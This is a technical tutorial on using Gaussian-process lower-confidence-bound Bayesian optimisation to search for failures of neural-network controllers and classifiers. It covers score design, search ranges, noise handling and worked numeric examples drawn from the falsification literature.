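# Searching for a neural network's failures with a Gaussian-process lower confidence bound

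## The problem: finding a failure with few test runs

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the lowest or highest value of a function when every evaluation takes a lot of time or money. Engineers mostly use it to find good settings, such as the gains of a robot's controller. People who test neural networks use it to find the conditions under which a fixed network performs worst. One of the simplest versions fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. It then tests the condition that minimises the lower confidence bound, which is the model's prediction minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

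The tester starts with a network, or a larger system that contains one, and a set of inputs or test conditions x. Running the system at x gives a score f(x). Lower scores are worse, and a score of zero or below counts as a failure. An input that produces a failure is called a counterexample, or falsifying input, and the search for one is called falsification. The tester knows little about f beyond the results of the runs, and can do only a limited number of runs, called the budget.

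In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to move a small simulated robot arm to a target, using proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then varied six numbers that determine the whole run: two coordinates of the target, two disturbances to the arm's state and two to its velocity. A run fails if the arm both misses the target and rotates more than it should. They had a budget of 200 runs.

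A budget of 200 test runs is large for driving tests. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) reports that a single test in a driving simulator can take several minutes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) used a budget of 20 scenarios.

### What random sampling misses

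The obvious way to use a limited number of test runs is to draw inputs at random. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) call this the naive approach in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*. It can easily miss rare failures. If a fraction p of the input space fails, N random runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For 200 runs, that probability is about 13% when p = 1% and 82% when p = 0.1%.

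The robot arm falls in this range. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the 200 random runs ten times, and three of the repeats found no counterexample. This suggests that roughly 0.6% of the space fails, though ten repeats give only a loose estimate. At that rate, a tester would need about 500 random runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

Commercial systems can be much harder to break. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planner by adding noise to its estimate of the position of a car cutting in ahead. The planner uses rules and optimisation, and nothing in their description indicates that it is learned. They ran 2,000 random episodes over 26 hours and saw no collisions. A planner that collides once in 1,000 such episodes on average would still produce no collisions in 2,000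 episodes about 14% of the time. Two guided searches, neither of which used a Gaussian process, each found collisions within 300 episodes, but each had already used 1,000 episodes for training, so they saved fewer episodes than the 300 figure suggests.

Random sampling works well when failures are common. In the same study, a textbook car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, failed in 40.1% of random episodes, so finding a failure did not require a guided search. How rare failures are also depends on the requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools, in which one test system is a neural network that holds a magnet in the air. With freely shaped input signals, random testing found a violation of the network's requirement in all ten repeats, after 38.6 runs on average. When the allowed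 position error was raised from about 3% to about 4% of the reference value, random testing found nothing in ten repeats of up to 1,500 runs. A guided search does not guarantee success on such rare failures either. The competition's Bayesian optimisation entry also found nothing, while a tool based on tree search succeeded in nine of ten repeats.

### Gradients, and when they make the method unnecessary

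A gradient gives the direction in input space along which the score falls fastest, so a tester who has it can move toward lower scores instead of guessing. Neural networks are differentiable, so gradients are available when the tester has the network's weights and is testing the network by itself. One backward pass then gives the slope of a differentiable score with respect to every input at once.

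Often the tester can't compute derivatives of the score. A supplier may keep the weights private and let the tester only submit inputs and see outputs. Or the network may run in a loop with a simulator, so that the score depends on many time steps of physics and of other vehicles' behaviour, computed by code that supplies no derivatives. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term black box for any system whose internals are unknown or too complex to reason about. This generally includes networks with millions or billions of parameters, even when their weights are open. For small networks, mathematical verification of the weights can determine whether a failure exists without any search.

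A tester can also estimate gradients from runs alone, by changing one input slightly at a time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) mentions such finite differences as a workable method with traditional simulators like MuJoCo and Bullet. Each estimate takes a baseline run plus one run per input, so the arm's six inputs require seven runs for each downhill step. A limit of 200 runs therefore allows 28 steps, which may all lead toward a local minimum that isn't the lowest one.

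Differentiable simulators pass gradients from a loss back to the simulation's inputs, which allows far more efficient optimisation, as *Physics-Grounded Differentiable Simulation for Soft Growing Robots* (2025) describes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025), a car's planner uses gradients from the simulator to improve its next action, and a tester could use the same gradients to worsen the outcome. If the whole chain from input to score is differentiable and runs take little compute, gradient descent from many random starting points is the natural choice and a Gaussian process adds little.

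The method is less useful when test runs take little time, even if gradients are unavailable, because refitting the model and choosing the next input also take computing time. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends Bayesian optimisation mainly where each evaluation takes a lot of time or other resources.

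### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) uses the scores from a few tested inputs to predict the score of every untested input, with an error bar that widens with distance from the tested ones. Formally, it models the scores at any finite set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. The tester chooses its prior mean, kernel and noise level.

The prior mean m is the prediction before any run, usually the same number everywhere. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the scores at two inputs, and so expresses how far a result at one place carries over to another. A common choice is the squared exponential,

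k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the standard deviation of the score before any run and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which the correlation fades. At a distance of one length-scale the correlation is 0.61; at three it is 0.01. A long length-scale amounts to assuming that the score changes slowly, and a short one that each run is informative only about its close surroundings. The Matérn kernels, the other usual family, allow rougher functions.

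Two runs at the same x can give different scores, for example because other traffic in the simulator moves at random. The model represents this noise as an independent normal error with variance σₙ² added to each score. For the robot arm, the six numbers determine the run, so σₙ² can be close to zero.

After n runs at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the prediction at a new input x is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

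μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

- y is the list of n scores seen so far, and y − m their deviations from the prior mean.
- k(x) is the list of covariances between the new input and each tried one.
- K is the n × n table of covariances among the tried inputs.
- I is the identity matrix, so σₙ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

The posterior mean μ(x) is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between observed scores and the prior mean, with more weight on runs near x. The inverse matrix keeps two neighboring runs, which carry nearly the same information, from counting double. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and shrinks according to how much information nearby runs provide about the score at x. Its square root σ(x), the posterior standard deviation, measures uncertainty about the underlying score. The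 result of a single noisy run at x would vary more, with variance σ²(x) + σₙ².

An example with one run shows how the formulas work. Suppose m = 1, s = 1, there is no noise, and the run scored 0.2. A tenth of a length-scale away, the prediction is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One length-scale away, the prediction is 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length-scales away, the run has almost no effect, and the prediction is 0.99 with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1.

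Ghosh and colleagues set m to zero, as does *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), whose analysis underlies much of the theory of this search. This is generally harmless because one can subtract a constant from every score. In failure search, the choice needs more care because zero is also the line between pass and fail. With raw scores and m = 0, the model predicts a score exactly on that line for every unexplored region.

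### Choosing the next input

An acquisition rule is the formula that determines the next input from μ and σ. Exploitation means trying inputs because their predicted scores are low, and exploration means trying them because their scores are uncertain. Either one alone fails, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose only one condition matters, such as the gap x at which another car cuts in, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The length-scale is 1, m and s are both 1, and there is no noise. Two runs have given 0.3 at x = 2 and 0.9 at x = 8. The controller fails between 5.3 and 5.8, but the tester doesn't know this.

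Pure exploitation picks the input with the lowest μ(x). Here that is x = 2, which has already been tried, because the prediction rises towards 1 on either side of it. The simulator returns 0.3 again, the model does not change, and the search repeats the same run until no test runs are left. The same problem occurs less obviously with more data. Srinivas and colleagues note that this kind of search commits too early and often ends up in a shallow local minimum, far from the best value.

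Pure exploration picks the input with the largest σ(x), which is x = 5, midway between the two runs. Suppose the score there is 0.1, a near miss. A sensible tester would now look around 5, but pure exploration tests the two ends of the range next, and then the neighbourhoods of 3.5 and 6.5. It would choose the same inputs if the score at 5 were excellent, because σ² does not depend on y. (The scores do affect the choice if the tester uses them to re-estimate the length-scale after each run.) Pure exploration is good for learning about the whole function. Srinivas and colleagues show that it gathers at least 63% of the maximum information that the same number of inputs could provide. But a tester has little use for precise knowledge of the regions where the controller is plainly safe.

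The lower confidence bound, μ(x) − κσ(x), puts both motives into one number, with the constant κ setting the balance.

Theorists judge such rules by regret, which is how far the score of a tried input lies above the lowest possible score. The sum over all runs is the cumulative regret. Dividing it by the number of runs gives the average regret, and the best run so far has a regret no higher than this average. The tester can't observe regret because the lowest score is unknown. Regret also doesn't measure whether a run found a counterexample, which is what the tester cares about. A run that scores −0.1 when the lowest score is −0.4 has a regret of 0.3 but is still a counterexample. If the lowest score is 0.05, no counterexample exists, even though a run can have zero regret.

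### One failure, the worst failure, or many

How to judge a search depends on the tester's goal. Someone deciding whether a controller is ready for release may need only one counterexample, and can stop at the first score of zero or below. The falsification competition uses this approach, recording how many repeats found a failure and how many runs that took.

An engineer who wants to know how bad failures can get has to keep searching past the first one for the lowest score. This makes sense only if scores below zero reflect severity, so that −0.4 is a worse outcome than −0.1. Ghosh and colleagues interpret their scores this way, ranking failures by danger. Of the three goals, finding the lowest score fits regret best.

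Repairing the controller requires finding different kinds of failure, but a search for low scores favours more runs wherever it has already found very low ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the general drawback of falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure. In the truck study, one guided search produced collisions in 94.6% of its 300 episodes but was prone to repeating a single pattern, while the other produced only nine collisions, which were more varied. Ghosh and colleagues and Shahrooei and colleagues both report how many counterexamples each method found, but these counts do not show how many distinct faults those counterexamples represent.

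Two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often the system will fail in use, also require a probability distribution over the inputs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats these as safety-validation tasks alongside falsification. The lower confidence bound includes no such distribution, so a counterexample found with it may be a condition that the robot arm or the car would meet every day or almost never.

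## Defining the score and the inputs to search

Before the first run, the tester has to decide how to score a run and which conditions to vary. The sign of the score has to match the verdict, and the score should fall gradually as conditions get closer to a failure. The Gaussian process can predict a low score under untried conditions only if runs under similar conditions have scored lower than usual.

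A yes/no outcome lacks this gradual fall. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the prior mean m is 1. Until the first failure, every entry of y − m is zero, so the posterior mean is 1 everywhere and the lower confidence bound is 1 − κσ(x). For any positive κ, this is lowest where σ(x) is largest, so the search only explores and finds a small failure region only by chance.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* handles yes/no outcomes by replacing 0 and 1 with numbers slightly inside that range and fitting the GP to their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that the predictions can be read as probabilities of failure. The converted data still take only two values, so they don't show how close a passing run came to failing. The paper notes that a graded measure of failure, where one exists, makes the model more informative.

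### Margins for classifiers

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A good score is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is zero exactly when the correct class ties with another class for the highest logit.

The difference between the two classes' softmax probabilities has the same sign as the margin, but it is a much worse score. For a network with two classes, the numbers are:

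| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.999999996 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.46 |

An input change that cuts the margin from 20 to 10 is halfway to a misclassification, but it lowers the difference in probabilities by less than 0.0001. At any realistic noise level, the GP cannot distinguish this drop from noise. The difference falls almost entirely near the decision boundary, so the function is flat in most places and steep in a few, and a single length-scale describes it poorly. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) uses an objective that simplifies algebraically to this difference with the sign reversed.

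A tester who sees only probabilities can usually recover the margin. The softmax denominator cancels when the correct class's probability is divided by its strongest rival's, so the logarithm of that ratio equals the difference in logits. This fails if the supplier rounds the probabilities. With four decimals, every two-class input with a margin above about 10 has the same reported probabilities. The log-odds of the correct class against all the others together is a smooth alternative, but it crosses zero at a probability of 0.5, and a network with many classes can classify an input correctly when the correct class has a probability of only 0.4. The tester would therefore have to check each apparent failure against the predicted class.

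### Turning a requirement into a number

Corso and colleagues describe miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, as a common score for collision avoidance. In many simulators this distance stops at zero on contact, so a light touch and a severe crash get the same score. A search can therefore use miss distance to find a collision, but not to find the worst one.

Many requirements combine several conditions, or apply only during part of a run. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing these down, and its quantitative reading, known as robustness, turns each requirement into a score:

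- A comparison becomes a difference, so "speed at most 120" becomes 120 − speed.
- "And" becomes the minimum of the two parts' scores, and "or" becomes the maximum.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "Always" becomes the minimum over time, and "eventually" the maximum over time.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. One run peaks at about 119.6 and scores +0.42, so it passes, even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes. A second run reaches about 120.2 and scores −0.21, which makes it a counterexample.

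An "if … then" rule takes one more step. Ghosh and colleagues use the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is below 30%. "A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the rule holds if the battery is at 30% or more, or the height is under 3 m. With the battery level b as a fraction and the height h in metres, the score is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h):

| Battery | Height | b − 0.3 | 3 − h | Score | Verdict |
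|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 m | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | pass |
| 20% | 2 m | −0.1 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| 20% | 4 m | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | fail |
| 28% | 20 m | −0.02 | −17 | −0.02 | fail |

The last two rows show a problem with units. The drone that is 17 m too high gets the milder score because the maximum is the battery term. If the tester measures the battery in percentage points instead, the two failures score −1 and −2, and their order reverses. Both still count as failures, but a search for the worst failure would now favor the other one.

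In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine term can run into the thousands and the speed term only into the tens, so one can hide the other completely. They avoid combining the terms by using an algorithm that repeatedly chooses one part of the requirement to try to violate, based on how much progress each part has allowed so far. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference with this method.

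A simpler remedy is to divide each part by its typical range. Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know this range in advance. *BOCoDe* (2026), a benchmark collection for Bayesian optimisation, estimates it from the starting runs, which takes no extra evaluations. But it also subtracts each part's minimum so that the values run from 0 to 1. In failure search, that subtraction would move the line between pass and fail, which dividing by a positive number doesn't do.

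Even a correctly scaled score can be flat over most of the input space. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo, 2017) describes a small program that reads a series of numbers between −1 and 1. It adds one to a counter whenever a number is within 0.2 of zero, and otherwise resets the counter. With six numbers, the requirement fails only if the counter reaches six, so all six must be within 0.2 of zero, which happens in about one random input in 15,600. If the last number resets the counter, the first five have no effect on the score, so the score can't guide the search towards better values for them. The paper adds an intermediate requirement for each earlier step, which the search has to violate on the way to the final one. A tester who knows that a crash requires, for example, a missed detection followed by late braking could likewise score both events.

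### One Gaussian process for each part

Minimum and maximum also put kinks in the score. Where one part takes over from another, the slope changes abruptly, while the squared exponential kernel assumes a function with no kinks at all. Ghosh and colleagues therefore never fit a GP to the combined score. They fit one to each part, on the assumption that the parts are smooth, and apply the minimum and maximum afterwards:

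1. Write the requirement as a tree, with its parts g₁, …, g_q at the ends of the branches and a minimum or maximum at each joint.
2. After every run, record the value of each part and update that part's own GP.
3. For an untried input x, compute a lower bound for each part, lᵢ(x) = μᵢ(x) − κσᵢ(x).
4. Put these bounds into the tree in place of the parts, and run the input for which the result is lowest.

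If every lᵢ(x) lies below the true gᵢ(x), the combined bound lies below the true score, because a minimum or maximum never goes down when one of its entries goes up.

In the quadcopter example, suppose κ = 2 and there are two untried conditions. In the first, the GPs predict 0.05 for the battery part and 0.5 for the height part, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.4. The lower bounds are −0.03 and −0.3, and their maximum is −0.03. In the second, the predictions are 0.15 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, so the bounds are 0.13 and −1.2 and their maximum is 0.13. The rule picks the first condition because its maximum is lower. In the second, the drone almost certainly flies above 3 m, but it has enough charge to be allowed to.

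If a GP models g and the requirement contains "not g", the tree must use a lower bound on −g, which is the upper bound on g with its sign changed, −(μ(x) + κσ(x)). With a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and κ = 2, the bounds on g are 0 and 0.4, so the lower bound on −g is −0.4. Changing the sign of the lower bound on g instead gives 0, which is the upper bound on −g, and the search would avoid uncertain places rather than visit them. The easiest way to prevent this mistake is to fit the GP to −g directly, as the quadcopter example does by modelling b − 0.3 rather than 0.3 − b.

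The method also needs each part to be a single number per run, which is awkward for rules that must hold at every moment. Suppose the quadcopter climbs to 10 m on a full battery, comes down below 3 m with 60% left, and lands with 20%. It obeys the rule throughout. But over the flight, the lowest value of the battery part is −0.1 and that of the height part is −7. The maximum of these is −0.1, a false failure that arises because the two minima occur at different times. A tester can fit a separate GP to each part at a few fixed moments, or fit one GP to the minimum over time and accept the kinks that remain.

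Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with one input, minimising max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10. The lowest score is about −0.06, on a kink at w ≈ 3.93, and the score is zero or below on only about 1.6% of the range. They ran 15 repetitions, each with five random starting points and 50 further iterations. With separate GPs for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum in about 5 iterations in all 15 repetitions. With a single GP for the maximum, it took over 35 iterations and failed to settle there in 5 of the 15. In one plotted run, the true minimum lay outside the single GP's 95% interval, and the search ended at an input with a positive score.

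The single GP did poorly even compared with random sampling, since 50 random inputs would hit the failing stretch about 54% of the time, although reaching the exact minimum is a stricter test. But the comparison favors the separate GPs, because sine and cosine are very smooth and there was no noise. In real problems, the parts are often less smooth. For example, a closest distance is a minimum over time, so it has a kink wherever the moment of closest approach jumps. Separate GPs also found more counterexamples in the same paper's tests on trained controllers, which is better evidence that the method helps in practice.

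When the parts aren't available separately, the tester can use a rougher kernel, such as the Matérn 1/2 kernel in the Bayesian safety validation work, but then learns less from each run about nearby inputs. Another option is to change the formula, as *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) does by replacing the minimum for "and" with an additive rule. The score then changes when any part gets worse, not only when the lowest one does.

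### Choosing what to vary, and how far

A network that reads camera images has far too many input pixels for this kind of search, and most combinations of pixel values don't resemble anything a camera would record. The Bayesian safety validation study tested a neural network that finds runways in images, and varied only the approach angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator generated the image for each pair. The search therefore had two dimensions, and each failure was described by an angle and a distance, which an engineer can act on. Duan and colleagues change pixels directly, but they do so through a coarse grid over the regions that most affect the classification, and they keep the pixel values close to their original range.

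Inputs that vary over time need a similar reduction. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) describes a sine wave by its amplitude and period, and a stepped signal by its levels and switching times. For the speed-limit car, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds and interpolated in between, for ten search variables in total. Ramezani and colleagues use eight variables for the same car under one set of competition rules and 40 under another. They consider a standard GP search with a confidence bound suitable for up to about ten variables. Larger problems need the special methods covered later.

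The reduction also limits which failures the search can find. A car that fails only when the driver taps the brake for half a second will pass every test in which the brake values are many seconds apart. Adding variables lets the search reach such failures, but the same number of runs must then cover a larger space.

The ranges determine whether a failure is realistic. Ghosh and colleagues set theirs around the values used in training because a simulator's parameters only estimate the real ones, and a counterexample near the training values could therefore occur on the real robot. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* recommends basing the distribution of disturbances on real-world data or expert knowledge, and the same sources can supply ranges. In the runway study, the assumed approach angles average 3 degrees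 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of approaches fall between 2 and 4 degrees, only a third of the range searched. A failure at 7 degrees shows where the detector stops working but implies little about ordinary landings.

The input limits matter because failures often occur at them. Ramezani and colleagues report that many benchmark requirements fail at corner points, where inputs take their highest or lowest allowed values. If the tester picked a limit for convenience, a counterexample at that limit may be an artefact of the choice.

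If the tester knows how likely each condition is, the search can also favor likelier ones. Corso and colleagues describe subtracting λp(x) from the score, where p(x) is the likelihood of the condition and λ is a weight chosen by the tester. The adjusted score can be negative for a run that passed, so the original score must still determine whether a run failed. Because p(x) is known beforehand, the tester can fit the GP to the original score and subtract λp(x) only when choosing the next input. Similar penalties can discourage scenarios in which other drivers break traffic laws.

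Rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 also helps, because a kernel with one length-scale otherwise treats a change of one degree and a change of one metre as equally large. *BOCoDe* rescales the variables this way for all the methods it compares.

### How many starting points

The first few inputs must be chosen without the model. Random draws work, but they can leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling divides each variable's range into as many slices as there are points and puts one point in each slice. Halton and Sobol sequences are fixed lists of points that fill the space evenly.

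Advice on the number of starting points varies widely. A common convention is ten per search variable, while Ramezani and colleagues use two and *BOCoDe* uses one. For the six-variable robot arm with its 200 runs, these rules give 60, 12 and 6. On a two-variable problem with a limit of 20 runs, ten per variable would use all the runs.

The evidence favours using few starting points. *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization* (Bossek, Doerr and Kerschke, 2020) compared 40 ways of choosing them on 720 problems, built from 24 standard test functions with 2 to 10 variables and limits of 16 to 512 evaluations. Results tended to get worse as the starting points took up a larger share of the evaluations, and Halton points did best overall. There were many exceptions, and on some problems pure random or evenly spread sampling beat every version of the guided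 search. The study used expected improvement rather than a lower confidence bound as its acquisition rule, so its results may not carry over exactly.

Two smaller comparisons had similar results. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that, on a ten-variable test function, the search progressed faster early on with one to five initial points per variable than with ten. *Investigating Bayesian optimization for expensive-to-evaluate black box functions* (2022) found little difference between one and ten per variable, because the search soon made up for the missing information. Two per variable, spread evenly, is a reasonable default. Each point is a real test run, so the tester should check it for a failure before fitting any model.

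### Noisy scores

If the same x can give different scores, the tester has to decide what counts as a failure: a single bad run, a bad average, or failing more often than some limit. The GP models the average score at each input, which isn't always the right quantity to search on. Suppose one condition has an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and another has an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, the first fails in about 5% of runs and the second in about one in 30,000. But if the two averages are equally uncertain, the second has the lower confidence bound, so the search picks it over the first. The ranking is reliable only if the noise is about equally large everywhere, which the basic GP assumes.

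Fixing the simulator's random seed removes the noise by making every run repeatable, but a condition that passes with one seed may fail with another. Ghosh and colleagues instead include the uncertain quantities, such as sensor errors, in x. This also lets the search look for unlucky combinations, but it adds dimensions to the search.

Where noise remains, the tester can estimate its variance σₙ² by running one or two of the starting inputs several times. The tester can also run every input several times and use the average score, or the share of runs that failed. Averaging five runs cuts the noise variance to a fifth, but 200 runs then cover only 40 different inputs. If the search only needs the average score, it is usually better to spread the runs over more inputs, because the GP already pools information from neighbouring ones. Noise also makes it riskier to start with too few inputs.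 *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) warns that too few starting points give a poor model, and too many leave few runs for the search. The paper's evenly spaced grid of starting points suits only a few variables, because with six, even two positions per variable require 64 runs.

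## Running the search step by step

With the score, the ranges and the starting inputs settled, the search is a loop that runs one test at a time:

1. Run the system at each starting input and check every score for a failure.
2. Fit the GP to all the scores so far, which gives μ(x) and σ(x) at every input.
3. Find the input x with the lowest value of LCB(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x).
4. Run the system at that input and record the score.
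5. If the score is zero or below, report a counterexample and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, unless the budget is used up.

The version that Ghosh and colleagues give carries on after the first failure and returns the lowest score it has seen at the end.

The rule in step 3 was in use by 1992, when Cox and John's *A statistical method for global optimization* used lower confidence bounds both to choose the next evaluation and to decide when to stop. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010), they called the method Sequential Design for Optimization and left the choice of κ to the user. Srinivas and colleagues wrote the same rule for maximisation, as μ(x) + √β σ(x), and named it GP-UCB, for upper confidence bound. Their main addition was a set of formulas for β that come with guarantees. They took the idea from the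 multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and does well by playing the one whose payout could plausibly be highest. In failure search, the tester instead runs the condition whose score could plausibly be worst.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs a driving controller under one condition x, such as road wetness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GP has a prior mean of 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.2, and there is no noise. One run scored 0.6 at x = 0.2, and another scored 0.3 at x = 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, the tester considers only four values of x for the next run: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0.

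The candidate at 0.4 lies one length-scale from both runs, so its correlation with each is 0.607. The two runs have a correlation of 0.135 with each other, which lowers the weight on each of them to 0.607/1.135 = 0.534. The scores lie 0.4 and 0.7 below the prior mean, so the prediction is 1 − 0.534 × (0.4 + 0.7) = 0.412. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.534 × 0.607 = 0.352, and its square root is 0.593. The same formulas give the other rows:

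| x | μ | σ | LCB, κ = 0.1 | LCB, κ = 1 | LCB, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.412 | 0.593 | 0.353 | **−0.181** | −0.774 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0 | **0.300** | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 0.406 | 0.464 | 0.359 | −0.058 | −0.522 |
| 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.991 | 0.812 | −0.080 | **−1.070** |

The bold entries are the lowest in their columns. With κ = 0.1, the search gets stuck repeating the run at 0.6, as pure exploitation would. With κ = 1, it tries a point between the two runs, where the predicted score is fairly low and the uncertainty is moderate. With κ = 2, it goes to the far end of the range, where the two runs provide almost no information.

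The search switches from one point to another at the value of κ where their bounds are equal. For 0.4 and 0.6, this happens when 0.412 − 0.593κ = 0.300, so κ is about 0.19. For 0.4 and 1.0, κ is about 1.25. The search never selects 0.7 at any κ, because the predicted score there is almost the same as at 0.4 and the uncertainty is smaller.

Suppose the next run returns exactly the predicted score. The posterior mean then stays the same everywhere, and only the uncertainty shrinks. After a run at 0.4, the search with κ = 1 has bounds of 0.412 at 0.4, 0.300 at 0.6, 0.041 at 0.7 and −0.074 at 1.0, so it tries 1.0 next. The search with κ = 2 runs 1.0 first. Its lowest bound is then −0.768 at 0.4, so it makes the same two runs in the opposite order. The search with κ = 1 finds the failure one run sooner if the controller fails only at 0.4, and the search with κ = 2 does if it fails only at 1.0.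 The tester can't tell from the two starting scores which case applies.

A surprising score can change which point the search tests next. Suppose the run at 0.4 had returned 0.05, a near miss, and the tester had added x = 0.5 to the list. The prediction at 0.5 falls from 0.318 to 0.074, and its lower bound with κ = 1 is −0.060. The bound at 1.0 is higher, at −0.011, so the search tests 0.5 before moving to the far end.

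### Fitting the model each round

The example took the prior mean, the prior standard deviation and the length-scale as given. In practice software usually estimates them again after every run, by maximum likelihood: it picks the settings under which the observed scores would have been most probable. With C = K + σₙ²I, it maximises

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises settings that make the observed scores surprising. The second penalises settings so loose that almost any scores would fit.

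This works badly with very few runs. If the tester keeps the length-scale at 0.2 but estimates the other two settings from the scores 0.6 and 0.3, the best prior mean is 0.45 and the best standard deviation is 0.16. The search with κ = 1 would then choose x = 0.7. More seriously, even with κ = 2 all four lower bounds would be above zero, as if two passing runs had nearly ruled out a failure. A tester can avoid this by fixing m and s from knowledge of the score until there are more runs, or by putting a prior distribution on the settings. Brochu and colleagues mention the log-normal as a common choice of prior. A tester can also check the fitted model before relying on it, as Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) recommend in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others.

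### Why the rule works

A short argument supports the rule. Srinivas and colleagues prove the version for maximisation as a lemma. The argument assumes only that, at every input, the true score f(x) lies within κσ(x) of the prediction μ(x). Let x* be the input with the lowest score and x′ the input the rule chooses.

1. By the assumption, f(x*) is at least μ(x*) − κσ(x*).
2. The rule chose x′ because its bound is the lowest, so μ(x*) − κσ(x*) is at least μ(x′) − κσ(x′).
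3. By the assumption again, f(x′) is at most μ(x′) + κσ(x′).

The first two steps put f(x*) at or above μ(x′) − κσ(x′). Subtracting this from the third gives

f(x′) − f(x*) ≤ 2κσ(x′).

The left side is the regret of the chosen input. A poor choice is therefore possible only where the uncertainty is large, and a run there removes much of that uncertainty. Without noise, σ drops to zero at the input, while with noise of standard deviation σₙ, the new variance there is σ²σₙ²/(σ² + σₙ²). For example, a run at 0.4 with σₙ = 0.1 would cut σ there from 0.593 to 0.099. A run also reduces σ at nearby inputs. In the noise-free example, the run at 0.4 cuts σ at 0.5 from 0.422 to 0.134, but at 1.0, three length-scales away, only from 0.991 to 0.985.

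The inequality shows how small σ(x′) must be to guarantee a failure. Suppose the lowest score is −0.4 and κ = 2. Whenever the rule chooses an input with σ(x′) of 0.1 or less, the score there is at most −0.4 + 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0, so the run must be a counterexample. If the lowest score is only −0.01, σ(x′) must be 0.0025 or less. Deep failures can therefore be guaranteed at a much larger σ than shallow ones, though the search may happen to find either much earlier.

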